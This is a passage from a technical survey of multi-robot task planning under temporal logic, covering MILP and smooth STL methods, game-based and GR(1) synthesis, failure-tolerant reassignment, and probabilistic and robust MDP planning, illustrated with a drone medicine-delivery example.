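Their method extracts subtasks from the automaton's transitions. Suppose the team must collect medicine, deliver it, and at some point send a drone to the charger. The automaton has a separate path for each of the three permitted orders, since the charger visit can come first, second or last. The method merges these paths into a *partial order* whose only constraint is that collection precedes delivery. One drone can then visit the charger while another collects the medicine.

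A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) assigns the subtasks to robots and sets a time for each subtask. A MILP is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A path planner then plans the robots' moves between subtasks.

Much of the saving in computation comes from deleting all prohibitions ("not" conditions) from the automaton before assigning the subtasks, and restoring them only when planning the paths. Luo and Zavlanos solved problems with up to 10⁹⁰ product states this way, with collision avoidance included. They prove that the method is sound, and complete for a subclass of LTL. The proof requires certain conditions on the automaton, which held for all the meaningful formulas they tried. The plan is not guaranteed to be optimal.

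Long formulas are a separate obstacle because the automaton can grow exponentially with formula length. *Decomposition-based Hierarchical Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaces one long formula with a hierarchy of short ones. For example, a top formula might put the morning round before the evening round, and a lower formula would define each round. The planner splits every formula into subtasks, infers the order between subtasks of different formulas, and assigns the subtasks to robots with a MILP.

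Assigning tasks before planning paths can produce poor assignments. An assignment based only on distances might send two drones through the corridor at the same moment, and the need for one to wait would become apparent only during path planning. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) describes a search that assigns tasks and plans paths together.

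Partial orders also suit fleets that receive new missions while flying. In *HULK* (2026), the planner assigns the known, unfinished tasks to subteams over a limited horizon and repeats this as missions arrive. Each subteam divides its subtasks among its members. *HECTOR* (2026) defines a team by how many robots of each type it has, so the planner can decide what a team will do before choosing its members.

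With enough events, even the assignment problem becomes intractable. *Conditional Timed Partial Orders* (2026) proposes finding groups of events that depend closely on one another but have little connection to the rest of the plan. The planner solves a smaller MILP for each group and joins the results.

### Planning separately and meeting when necessary

Robots with local specifications can each plan in their own small product and need to coordinate only where tasks overlap. Bai and colleagues study a mixed case in which every robot has its own formula and the team shares another for joint tasks. A server picks a sequence of joint tasks that satisfies the team formula and allocates them to robots. Each robot adds its assigned tasks to its own formula, builds its own product, and finds its shortest path. The robots travel at their own pace and wait for each other only at joint tasks.

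Waiting can cause deadlock. If drone 1 waits at the clinic for drone 2 while drone 2 waits at the depot for drone 1, neither will ever move. Bai and colleagues prevent this by having all robots do joint tasks in the same order. To shorten the waits, the robots pass around a token, and the holder may change its route if this reduces the team's total time.

This method found a plan in 20 seconds for the three-robot problem that took the full product nearly 12 hours. After 195 seconds it had a plan with a total time of 330, slightly better than the full product's 333, because the product search had minimised travel without counting the waits. With 100 robots and six joint tasks, the first plan took 59 minutes. Bai and colleagues say planning time grows roughly in proportion to the number of robots, but it increased fivefold from 50 robots to 100.

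Their completeness proof deserves some caution. It assumes that the individual tasks don't affect each other or the joint ones, and that the formulas avoid the "next" operator. Its argument that every solution lies within the method's search space also requires the server to consider every suitable sequence of joint tasks, but the server tries only one of the shortest to save time. The server first rules out any step that needs more robots than the team can provide, but the choice of sequence still affects how good the final plan is. The method also leaves prohibitions to be checked during execution, so the drones' plan would not itself enforce the corridor rule.

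A joint plan from the full product has its own timing problem, because it assumes that the robots move in step. Suppose drone 1 is to cross the corridor at step 2 and drone 2 at step 3. If a headwind delays drone 1, both drones may be in the corridor at once even though each follows its list of moves exactly. *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning with LTL Constraints* (2012) gives an algorithm for computing when the robots must synchronise so that the plan remains correct despite varying travel times. Drone 2 would wait for a signal that the corridor is clear, which takes time and requires a working radio link.

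### Optimising a flight with binary variables

The automata method searches a finite graph, whereas STL formulas concern continuous quantities such as distance. STL planners therefore usually treat the flight as an optimisation problem. The planner solves for the control inputs at each time step, subject to the drones' equations of motion, and either maximises the robustness or requires it to be positive. Standard solvers handle robustness badly because it consists of nested minima and maxima.

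One remedy is to encode them with variables that can only be 0 or 1. Let μ(t) be 2 minus the distance to the clinic at sample t, and let r be the robustness of "eventually within 2 m of the clinic", which is the largest μ(t). Tumova and colleagues give the *big-M* encoding:

- r ≥ μ(t) for every t
- r ≤ μ(t) + M(1 − δ(t)) for every t
- the δ(t) add up to at least 1

Each δ(t) is 0 or 1, and M is a large constant. If δ(t) is 1, r cannot exceed μ(t). If δ(t) is 0, M makes the constraint irrelevant. In the four-sample flight from the earlier robustness example, the values of μ are −8, −4, 0.5 and −2. Setting δ to 1 at sample 2 gives r = 0.5, and setting it to 1 at any other sample contradicts the first constraint.

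Solvers handle such problems by *branch and bound*. They first let each δ be a fraction, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives an upper bound on r. They then fix the δs at 0 or 1 one by one, and discard any branch whose bound is no better than the best plan so far. In the example, M = 100 with every δ at one quarter allows r = 67, although the true value is 0.5, and a bound this loose rules out almost no branches. M = 8.5 would give exactly 0.5 here, but M has to be chosen before the flight is known, so it must be large enough for every possible flight.

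Thompson, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Planning with Metric Temporal Logic Using Reachability Analysis and Hybrid Zonotopes*, identify these loose limits and the number of binary variables as the main causes of long run times. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables, and teams need many of them. To keep two drones apart using linear constraints in the plane, the planner has to decide at each step whether one is left of, right of, in front of or behind the other. For ten drones and 100 steps, that is 45 pairs × 100 steps × 4 options, or 18,000 binary variables. According to *Conditional Timed Partial Orders*, each deadline tightens the limits but also makes every branch slower to solve.

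Several methods reduce the number of binary variables. Thompson and colleagues represent all flights that satisfy the formula as a single set, a hybrid zonotope, and avoid big-M. This often needs only a tenth as many binary variables. *Multi-Agent Control Synthesis from Global Temporal Logic Tasks with Synchronous Satisfaction Requirements* (Yang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses a logarithmic number of binary variables to encode tasks that robots must perform simultaneously. For example, a logarithmic code can pick one of 128 moments with 7 variables instead of 128.

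*Scalable Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Coordination under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) separates motion planning from the joint problem. An ordinary single-robot planner first generates several alternative paths for each robot, and the STL problem then covers only task allocation and coordination. The method may therefore miss solutions that need a path outside this set.

For linear or convex problems, the mixed-integer approach is sound and complete and finds the globally best plan, but only for the chosen time steps and horizon. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Temporal Logic Task Planning for Multirobot Systems Under Permanent Robot Failures*, apply the same kind of program to co-safe LTL with a fixed horizon. If the program finds no plan of 20 steps, there may still be one of 21.

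Cui and colleagues' robots follow centrally computed paths without communicating, so the plan has to allow for breakdowns in advance. The basic version covers every combination of failed robots and failure times. With ten robots, 20 steps and at most two failures, there are 18,201 cases. Cui and colleagues note that this approach quickly becomes intractable.

### Smoothing the minimum and maximum

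The other remedy replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth functions, so that a solver can follow gradients and needs no binary variables. Vlahakis, Bahari Kordabad and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Temporal Logic Planning via Penalty Functions and Block-Coordinate Optimization*, use

- smooth minimum = −(1/Γ) · log Σ exp(−Γμ)
- smooth maximum = Σ μ exp(Γμ) / Σ exp(Γμ)

where each sum runs over the values of μ, and a larger Γ gives a closer approximation. The separation margins in the four-sample flight were 4, 2, 1 and 3. Their true minimum is 1. The smooth minimum is 0.56 with Γ = 1 and 0.999 with Γ = 5. For the distances to the clinic, the smooth maximum with Γ = 1 is 0.27, against a true value of 0.5.

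Neither function exceeds the true value, provided that "not" appears only directly in front of predicates, and any STL formula can be rewritten that way. A flight with positive smooth robustness therefore satisfies the formula, so the method is sound, but it is not complete. Tumova and colleagues explain that the solver converges only to a local optimum and may need a good initial guess, often one that already satisfies the formula. If the first guess sends a drone to the left of a building and the only workable route is on the right, every small change may make the flight worse, and the solver stops without a plan.

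### Updating one drone's plan at a time

Even a smooth problem is large if it contains the whole team's inputs. Vlahakis and colleagues exploit the fact that a team formula is often a conjunction of smaller ones, each of which concerns a single robot or a small group. Their method puts the formula into the objective as a penalty. It minimises

cost + λ · max(0, −smooth robustness)²

so a plan that satisfies the formula pays nothing extra, and a plan that violates it pays more the worse the violation.

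An inner loop keeps λ fixed and updates the inputs of one robot, or of a few robots in parallel, while the others' plans stay fixed. For each selected robot, it solves a small convex problem to find a direction of improvement, then halves the step until the objective falls enough. An outer loop raises λ and restarts the inner loop from the latest plan. Suppose a short flight has a cost of 10 but a smooth robustness of −2, while a detour has a cost of 60 and satisfies the formula. With λ = 1, the short flight scores 14, which is lower than the detour's 60, so it is preferred. If λ increases fivefold each time, as in the paper's experiments, it reaches 25 after two increases. The short flight then scores 110, so the detour is preferred.

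The method was tested on ten robots over 100 time steps. Each robot had to avoid obstacles and visit two regions within set time windows, and certain groups of robots had to meet. Harder versions added collision avoidance and an "until" requirement. With linear motion, the mean run time was between 2.4 and 14 seconds, depending on the version. With unicycle motion, in which a robot must turn to change direction, the mean was between 183 and 337 seconds. The method found a valid plan in all 100 runs of every version. A standard gradient-based solver, L-BFGS, was often faster when it worked, but it succeeded in only 68 to 92 runs out of 100. Two earlier methods from the same research group found no plan for the harder versions within 10,000 seconds.

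These plans satisfy their formulas only narrowly. Their mean robustness was between 0.003 and 0.014, on a map where robots count as having met when they are within 0.25 of each other, so a position error of 0.02 could break the formula. The margins are small because the penalty vanishes as soon as the smooth robustness reaches zero, after which the method only reduces cost, so a designer who wants a margin has to write it into the predicates.

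The theoretical guarantees are also weaker than the results. For a fixed λ, the inner loop can only approach points where the gradient is zero, and these may not satisfy the formula. The plan is guaranteed to be valid only if the outer loop approaches a plan with zero penalty. Vlahakis and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may not hold for nonlinear motion and general team formulas. However, the exact robustness of a finished plan is easy to compute, so the operator can check it before take-off.

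### Completeness and reported sizes

The table compares the guarantees each approach provides. The run times come from different tasks and computers, so they indicate only rough scale. The run time for STyLuS* also leaves out collision avoidance.

| Route | Complete? | Reported size and run time |
|---|---|---|
| Full product search | Yes | 3 robots, 4 joint tasks: nearly 12 hours (Bai and colleagues) |
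| STyLuS* | With a probability that approaches 1 | 200 robots: about 35 minutes (Kantaros and Zavlanos) |
| Subtasks with a partial order | For a subclass of LTL | Up to 10⁹⁰ product states (Luo and Zavlanos) |
| Separate products with synchronisation | Under the assumptions above | 100 robots, 6 joint tasks: 59 minutes (Bai and colleagues) |
| Mixed-integer STL | For linear or convex problems with a fixed horizon | Worst-case time exponential in the binary variables (Thompson and colleagues) |
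| Smooth STL, one robot at a time | No, only sound | 10 robots: 2.4 to 337 seconds on average (Vlahakis and colleagues) |

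## Planning against the worst the environment can do

In worst-case planning, the designer lists what the environment may do at each step, and the planner looks for a policy that satisfies the specification whatever happens within that list. This requires no probability estimates. The computed chance of 0.978 for the corridor is accurate only if the estimated gust risk is accurate. A plan that takes the detour is correct whatever the gust risk is, even if the wind changes from day to day or gusts come in clusters.

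### A game on the drone map

Synthesis then becomes a game between the team and its environment. At each step, the team picks an action and an imagined opponent picks one of the outcomes the model allows. The team wins if the resulting trace satisfies the formula. A *winning strategy* is a policy that guarantees a win whatever the opponent does, and the *winning region* is the set of states from which the team has such a strategy.

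Suppose that when a drone tries to leave the corridor, the wind may let it through, hold it there, or push it into the no-fly zone, while moves elsewhere always succeed. The task, ¬nofly₁ U clinic₁, is to reach the clinic without first entering the no-fly zone. The planner works backwards from a set containing only the clinic. Each round adds every region outside the no-fly zone from which some action can lead only to regions already in the set.

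| Round | Region added | Winning move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clinic | None needed |
| 1 | Charger | Fly to the clinic |
| 2 | Depot | Fly to the charger |
| 3 | Pharmacy | Fly to the depot |
| 4 | None | |

Round 4 adds nothing, so the set has reached a *fixed point* and is the winning region. The corridor is never added, because every action there may end in the no-fly zone. The winning strategy from the pharmacy is the detour, which takes three moves.

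For a safety formula such as G ¬nofly₁, the planner starts with every region except the no-fly zone. It then repeatedly removes any region where every available action could lead outside the remaining regions. Here it removes only the corridor. A patrol needs both kinds of calculation. The inner one finds the states from which the drone can guarantee its next visit, and the outer one keeps only the states from which it can continue to guarantee visits forever.

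If the task depends on history, the planner plays the game on the product. The automaton generally has to be deterministic, because the drone cannot know which run will be accepting before the opponent moves. Tumova and colleagues note that some LTL formulas need a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has a more complex acceptance condition and whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

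### If the assumptions hold, the goals hold

Suppose the wind can hold a drone in the corridor but never push it into the no-fly zone. The corridor still isn't in the winning region, because the opponent can hold the drone there forever. In an MDP where each attempt fails with probability 0.08, the probability of being stuck forever is zero. Without probabilities, the designer has to exclude this case with an assumption such as GF calm, where "calm" means that the next move succeeds.

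Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is a fragment of LTL built for such specifications. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, give its form as

(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF J₁ᵉ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘᵉ) → (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ GF J₁ˢ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₙˢ).

The left side contains the assumptions about the environment and the right side the team's goals. On each side, θ restricts the start, ρ restricts every step and its successor, and each J must hold infinitely often. For drone 1's patrol, the formula could be

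GF calm → (G ¬nofly₁ ∧ GF pharmacy₁ ∧ GF clinic₁).

Designers have to rewrite some requirements to fit the allowed form. For "after every request, visit the clinic", they can add a flag that becomes true at each request and false at the next clinic visit, then require the flag to be false infinitely often.

Synthesis for full LTL takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 65,536 for n = 4 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6. GR(1) synthesis takes polynomial time in the number of game states and, as Tumova and colleagues point out, avoids building the Büchi automaton, but the number of joint states still grows with team size.

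Because the formula is an "if" statement, once an assumption fails it is true whatever the drones do, and the guarantee no longer covers the flight.

### Drones that see different things

In these games, a single controller sees everything and directs the whole team. Suppose instead that drone 1 can measure the wind in the corridor, drone 2 can see requests at the clinic, and they have no radio. Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that synthesis is undecidable in this situation, as *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (2026) recounts. No algorithm can determine, for every LTL formula, whether two processes with different inputs and no communication can satisfy it together. The proof shows that such an algorithm could also determine whether any given computer program ever stops (the halting problem), which is impossible.

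Bernd Finkbeiner and Sven Schewe showed in 2005 that synthesis is undecidable exactly when the communication structure contains an *information fork*, in which two processes each receive information from the environment that is hidden from the other (*Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017)). A one-way radio link between two drones can therefore make synthesis decidable. If drone 1 sends drone 2 everything it observes, none of its information is hidden from drone 2, so there is no fork.

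The problem can remain decidable even if a different drone becomes the better-informed one during the mission. *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015) proves this for a class of games in which the order of who knows more can change over time. However, according to *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017), the problem can be undecidable even without a fork if all processes must run the same program.

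Because the problem is undecidable, no method works for every formula, but particular missions may still be solvable. *Bounded synthesis* fixes the size of the drones' controllers, searches all controllers of that size, and tries a larger size if none works. It eventually finds finite controllers that work if any exist. If none exist, the search can go on forever, so the operator may never learn that the mission is impossible.

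### How much wind a plan survives

For continuous motion, the opponent's choices are disturbances from a bounded set, such as all winds up to a certain speed. *Robust STL Control Synthesis under Maximal Disturbance Sets* (2024) defines a controller as disturbance-robust if every trajectory that disturbances in the set can produce satisfies the STL formula. The disturbance may depend on what the drone has done so far but not on what it will do next.

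The method in the 2024 paper searches for the controller and the largest survivable set together, so the designer does not have to fix the set in advance. Suppose a drone enters the corridor 3 m from the no-fly zone, needs 20 seconds to cross, and can fly sideways against the wind at 2 m/s. A steady wind of w m/s towards the zone moves it by 20 × (w − 2) metres, so it stays out of the zone as long as w is below 2.15. If it crosses in 10 seconds, the limit rises to 2.3. The controller and the limit depend on each other, so it makes sense to optimise them jointly. The operator can then compare the limit with the forecast.

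This limit is the strongest wind that the controller can counteract during flight, whereas STL robustness measures the margin of one trajectory. Finding the limit can take a lot of computation. Tumova and colleagues note that one family of game-based methods for continuous motion requires at least an approximate solution to a high-dimensional partial differential equation.

### Formulas that tolerate delays

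Travel times can also vary within bounds. In *Robust Multi-Robot Optimal Path Planning with Temporal Logic Constraints*, Ulusoy, Smith and colleagues (2012) let each of robot i's travel times differ from the plan by up to a fraction ρᵢ. If the mission repeats forever and the robots never synchronise, even a tiny error can eventually reverse the order of two events. Suppose drone 1 should act 10 seconds before drone 2, but drone 1 can be slow and drone 2 fast by the same percentage. An error of about 4.8 percent is enough to reverse the order if drone 1's action is due after 100 seconds, and 0.5 percent is enough if it is due after 1,000 seconds.

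Such reversals don't affect a formula that is *trace-closed*, meaning that any trace that satisfies it still does after events are reordered, as long as each robot's own events stay in order. GF pharmacy₁ ∧ GF clinic₂ is trace-closed because neither drone has to wait for the other. The corridor rule and "Drone 2 stays away from the clinic until drone 1 has reached the pharmacy" are not trace-closed. Ulusoy and colleagues prove that a plan for a trace-closed formula stays correct regardless of timing errors. Their algorithm first tests whether the formula is trace-closed and stops if it isn't.

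Delays can still make a correct plan slow, so the robots wait for each other once per cycle. In an experiment, two robots repeatedly gathered and uploaded data on a model road network, with travel times that could deviate by up to 9 percent for one robot and 4 percent for the other. The plan allowed at most 57 seconds between uploads if there were no delays, and the method guaranteed at most 82.65 seconds with them. Over 13 minutes, the longest measured gap was 64 seconds. When the robots didn't wait for each other, the gap reached 92 seconds after about six and a half minutes. Planning for just these two robots took 35 minutes.

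### When no plan wins

A more basic objection to worst-case planning is that a winning strategy may not exist. Suppose a storm can also push a drone into the no-fly zone as it flies from the depot to the charger. The backward calculation now adds the charger in round 1 and then stops. The depot and the pharmacy are outside the winning region, so no plan guarantees a delivery from either. Staying at the depot forever is safe but doesn't deliver the medicine.

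The game's result is the same whether the storm strikes on one flight in ten or one in ten million. If the risk per attempt is 2 percent in the corridor and one in 100,000 on the detour, an operator would choose the detour, but both routes lose in the game, so it doesn't rank one above the other. A planner that maximises the probability of success would choose the detour.

Defenders of the approach can answer that the failure shows which assumption is missing. For example, the designer could install a wind sensor at the depot and assume that a calm reading means the next move is free of gusts, and that calm readings occur infinitely often. Waiting at the depot for a calm reading and then taking the detour is then a winning strategy for the drone. But the assumption sets no limit on the wait, so it cannot guarantee delivery within ten minutes. Someone also has to check how often a gust follows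 a calm reading. If this can happen at all, the operator has to decide what probability of it is acceptable, even though the approach was meant to avoid probabilities.

Tumova and colleagues list further responses, such as revising the specification, minimising its violation, or giving the robot new skills.

### Repairing assumptions during the mission

An assumption that seemed reasonable at design time may prove false during the mission. Georgescu and colleagues monitor the assumptions while the system runs. When one fails, a learning program weakens it just enough to allow what has been observed. A GR(1) solver then checks whether the goals are still achievable under the weaker assumptions. If they aren't, the solver produces a strategy the environment could use to block them, and the learning program uses that strategy to weaken the goals. The new controller comes with a proof that it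 meets the revised goals under the revised assumptions.

One test uses a simulated mine pump that must run after high water but stay off after methane, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action can satisfy both rules, so the repair changes the first rule to "pump after high water unless there is methane". A reinforcement learning agent chooses the pump's actions, and a *shield* blocks those that lead out of the winning region.

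The fixed controller built from the original specification had a success rate of 1.00 in training and 0.00 once the assumption could fail. The agent with the adaptive shield had a rate of 1.00 in both cases. A fixed controller built in advance from the repaired specification also scored 1.00, but its average reward was lower, at −1,018 compared with −765 for the agent with the adaptive shield. The success rates are measured against the repaired goals, so 1.00 doesn't mean that the pump met the original goals.

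In the video game *Seaquest*, the submarine's oxygen started to run out twice as fast as assumed. The repaired shield still kept the submarine from running out of oxygen, and it dropped a goal of reaching a diver only when that goal had become impossible.

Both tests have a single agent, and Georgescu and colleagues leave teams to future work. The method also depends on the system surviving the first violation. If a gust has to push a drone into the no-fly zone before the team learns that the detour is exposed to storms, the repair comes too late for that flight.

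### Replanning around people

Replanning can also deal with obstacles missing from the model. In *Reactive and human-in-the-loop planning and control of multi-robot systems* (Yu, Fedeli and Dimarogonas, 2023), each robot has its own LTL formula and replans when it senses something unexpected. If the robots can communicate, they share their planned paths and replan in order of priority when two paths cross the same region. Otherwise, each robot repeatedly optimises its next few moves, with penalties for coming close to obstacles or to *trap states*, from which it could no longer complete its task.

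In a 5 by 6 metre room, two communicating ground robots resolved four conflicts in 140 seconds. In a second test, the robots did not communicate and a person walked through the room. The robots replanned 14 times in 120 seconds. They avoided collisions and completed their tasks.

Yu and colleagues guarantee that the robots complete their tasks "whenever it is feasible". This guarantee is weaker than a winning strategy, because an earlier move may already have put a robot in a situation where a person can block it. The version without communication also reacts to where obstacles are now, without planning for everywhere they could go next.

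### Reassigning tasks after a failure

A robot failure can turn a winning position into a losing one. Cui and colleagues plan for every combination of failures in advance, which quickly becomes intractable. If the failure probabilities are known, a planner can maximise the chance of success instead. It can also wait for a failure and then change as little of the plan as possible.

*Resilient Temporal Logic Planning in the Presence of Robot Failures* (Kalluraya, Pappas and Kantaros, 2023) handles robot failures by searching for the shortest chain of task reassignments. Suppose drone 1's camera fails and the only other drone with a camera, drone 2, is busy relaying data. Drone 2 can take the photo if an idle drone 3 takes over the relay. The method repeats this search for every automaton transition that depends on the failed camera. A planner then replaces the affected parts of the routes and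 starts from scratch only if that doesn't work.

In a simulation with seven drones, two failed early in the mission, which affected 892 transitions. Reassignment took 2.28 seconds and replanning 1.1 seconds. When another drone failed near the end, only one transition needed repair, and reassignment took 0.0013 seconds. In a team of 24 ground robots that lost eight, reassignment took 0.004 seconds and replanning 17 seconds. Reassignment doesn't always lead to a workable plan, because the method checks each transition separately and the robots may be unable to carry out the transitions in sequence.

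If too few robots are left to do every task, some tasks must be dropped. In *Minimum-Violation Temporal Logic Planning for Heterogeneous Robots under Robot Skill Failures* (Kalluraya, Zhou and Kantaros, 2024), the user sets a penalty for each task. When no idle robot can complete the chain, the method drops the lowest-penalty task that would free a suitable robot. Safety rules have an infinite penalty, so the planner never drops them. The table shows the total penalty for a simulated team of 24 robots whose tasks had penalties between 3 and 18.

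| Failed robots | Penalty if they fail near the start | Penalty if they fail at step 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 41 | 8 |
| 20 | 221 | 124 |
| 22 | 243 | 165 |

The team could lose half its robots without giving up any task. Later failures did less harm because the robots had already completed more of the mission.

The 2024 paper also reports a test with four small Crazyflie drones, in which lights stood in for cameras and an external tracking system measured the drones' positions. Three drones failed in flight, and the fourth took over their remaining tasks. Two photo tasks were due at the same moment, so it did the one with a penalty of 50 and dropped the one with a penalty of 20. Reassignment took about a millisecond and replanning took 0.06 seconds.

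Both methods assume that the team detects every failure immediately and that all robots can communicate with each other. They also assume that any robot with the right skill can take over a task, regardless of which robot did the previous one. The medicine delivery violates this last assumption. If drone 1 fails in the corridor while carrying the medicine, drone 2 can visit the clinic in its place but will arrive without the medicine.

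## Planning for the highest probability of success

On a stormy day, both routes from the pharmacy to the clinic can end in the no-fly zone, so neither guarantees success whatever the wind does. The clinic still needs its medicine, so the probabilistic approach accepts that some risk is unavoidable. The planner computes each policy's probability of satisfying the specification and chooses the policy with the highest probability.

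Suppose that on this day a drone in the corridor reaches the clinic with probability 0.90 and otherwise ends up in the no-fly zone. The detour begins with a safe move back to the depot, and each of its two remaining legs succeeds with probability 0.98. The detour succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so it is the better route, with a risk of failure of about 4 percent instead of 10.

### From a formula to a probability

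For a task with several steps, the planner again works on a product, this time of the MDP and a *deterministic* automaton, which has exactly one next state for each label. *A Framework for Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning under Uncertainty* (Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard construction. If an action leads from MDP state s to s′ with some probability, it leads from product state (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the state the automaton moves to from q on reading the label of s′.

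For the task "pick up, then deliver", a drone carrying medicine in the corridor is in the product state (corridor, carrying). Its next move leads to (clinic, delivered) with probability 0.90 and to (no-fly zone, failed) with probability 0.10. Because the formula is co-safe, the probability of satisfying it is the probability of reaching an accepting automaton state.

*Value iteration* computes the highest such probability. It gives accepting states the value 1 and all others 0, then repeatedly updates every non-accepting state s by

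V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In the earlier corridor model, where the drone tries again whenever the wind holds it in place, the corridor's value goes from 0 to 0.90, 0.972, 0.9778 and 0.9782, approaching the exact value of about 0.9783. After n rounds, the value is the probability of success within n attempts.

These values approach the answer from below, and a small change between rounds doesn't prove that the remaining error is small. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) lists several variants that address this. One of them, interval iteration, also computes an upper bound, so the planner can stop when the two bounds are close enough.

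A patrol has no final state to reach, so the planner looks for *end components*. An end component is a set of product states, with some of the actions available in each. Using only these actions, the drone never leaves the set and can get from any state in it to any other. Under any policy, the states that the drone visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. An end component is *accepting* if visiting all its states infinitely often satisfies the automaton's acceptance condition. Once the drone is in an accepting end component, some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. The highest satisfaction probability is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component, which value iteration can compute.

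On a calm day, the drone can patrol between the pharmacy and the clinic forever by the detour, so the product contains an accepting end component for G ¬nofly₁ ∧ GF pharmacy₁ ∧ GF clinic₁. On the stormy day, the product contains none. A round trip crosses four exposed legs, counting both directions. If each crossing carries a 2 percent risk, the drone completes 50 round trips safely with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.018. The probability of patrolling safely forever is 0 under every policy, so maximising it does not favour a safer route over a riskier one. A finite requirement, such as ten round trips, avoids this problem.

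### Checking a fixed policy

Once a policy fixes the action in every state, chance alone determines the next state, and the MDP becomes a *Markov chain*. If the policy needs no memory, the chain has the same states as the MDP. Verifying the policy means solving one linear equation per state, like the earlier p = 0.90 + 0.08p for the corridor. The chain can also be used to compute other quantities, such as the expected number of attempts, which is 1/0.92, or about 1.09.

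This works for any policy, including one a pilot wrote by hand. If the operator requires a success probability of at least 0.95 on the stormy day, the detour meets the requirement but the corridor does not.

PRISM and Storm are well-known tools for these calculations. The user describes the model in a high-level language and states the property, and the tool builds the states and computes the result. Users can extend Storm with short Python programs, as *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) demonstrates.

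### When the probabilities are uncertain

The detour's advantage depends on the estimated probabilities. Suppose the operator knows only that the probability of success is between 0.85 and 0.95 for the corridor and between 0.90 and 0.99 for each exposed leg of the detour.

| Route | Single estimate | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Detour | 0.9604 | 0.81 | 0.9801 |

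In the worst case, the choice reverses. The detour has two uncertain legs, and their worst values multiply to 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81.

A *robust MDP* applies this comparison to a whole model by replacing each known probability distribution with a set of possible ones. An imagined opponent, usually called nature, picks the distribution from the set that is worst for the drone, and the outcome is then drawn at random from that distribution. Nature is weaker than the wind in the worst-case game, because the wind could pick the outcome directly.

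Robust value iteration adds a minimum to the usual update:

V(s) = max over a of [min over P in the set for (s, a) of Σ P(s′) · V(s′)].

With intervals, the minimum is easy to find. The algorithm first gives every outcome its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the rest starting with the lowest-valued outcome, up to each outcome's limit. Suppose an attempt in the corridor succeeds with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, leaves the drone in place with 0.03 to 0.10, and ends in the no-fly zone with 0.01 to 0.06. The lowest probabilities add up to 0.89, which leaves 0.11. The algorithm adds 0.05 to the no-fly zone, raising it to its limit of 0.06, and the remaining 0.06 to staying in place, raising it to 0.09. The probability of success stays at 0.85, so the worst-case probability with retries is 0.85/(1 − 0.09), or about 0.934.

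The calculation assumes that the transition probabilities for each state and action can take their worst values independently, a condition called *rectangularity*. Wind may violate this condition. Suppose a west wind hinders the first exposed leg and helps the second, an east wind does the opposite, and the two success probabilities always add up to 1.89. If one leg's probability is 0.90, the other's is 0.99, so the detour's worst-case success probability is 0.891, which is again higher than the corridor's.

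Such dependencies make computation much harder. For discounted rewards, in which later rewards count for less, Suilen and colleagues report that evaluating a policy takes polynomial time if the sets are convex and rectangular, and that some optimal policy needs neither memory nor randomness. Without rectangularity, they report, evaluation is NP-hard and an optimal policy may need both. A planner that ignores the dependency gets a valid lower bound, but it may choose the wrong route, as in this example.

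### Minimising regret

A worst-case comparison ignores what a cautious choice might give up. *Regret* measures this loss as the difference between a policy's result and the best result possible if the true conditions were known. *Min-max regret* planning picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. For the two routes, the corridor's largest regret is 0.9801 − 0.85, or about 0.13, and the detour's is 0.95 − 0.81 = 0.14, so min-max regret planning picks the corridor by a narrow margin.

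*Min-Max Regret Task Allocation and Planning of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot System* (Liang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to unknown locations instead of unknown probabilities. Suppose a warehouse 10 minutes away certainly has the medicine, and a pharmacy 3 minutes away may have it. If the pharmacy doesn't, trying it first takes 12 minutes in total. A worst-case planner flies straight to the warehouse, because 10 is less than 12. But this choice has a regret of 7 minutes if the pharmacy has the medicine, while trying the pharmacy first has a regret of at most 2 minutes.

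In Liang and colleagues' setting, the robots start with one guaranteed location for each resource and a list of possible ones. For each task, the planner considers both going to the guaranteed location and exploring. It then creates a branch for every combination of possible findings. Two unexplored locations give four branches: both have the resource, neither does, only the first does, or only the second does. The planner discards a policy as soon as the estimated regret of one of its branches reaches the lowest maximum regret found so far. The finished plan is a tree, and the robots follow the branch that matches what they find.

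On a fixed map with three tasks in sequence, planning took 3 seconds for 9,000 robots. A baseline that used the mixed-integer part of Luo and Zavlanos's method took more than 23 minutes for 3,000 robots and failed for 6,000, even though it considered only the guaranteed places. The number of uncertain places limits planning more than the number of robots does, since the number of branches can grow exponentially as uncertain places are added.

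Whether exploration lowers a plan's cost depends on how common the resources are. In simulations with six robots, the regret-based plans cost more than the baseline's when resources were scarce. On a 60-by-60 map where the possible places were at least 20 units from the guaranteed ones, the regret-based plans cost less once each possible place had about a 50 percent chance of holding the resource. Liang and colleagues also tested teams of three and four ground robots. In both tests, a robot that had found nothing went on to the guaranteed place, and the team completed its mission.

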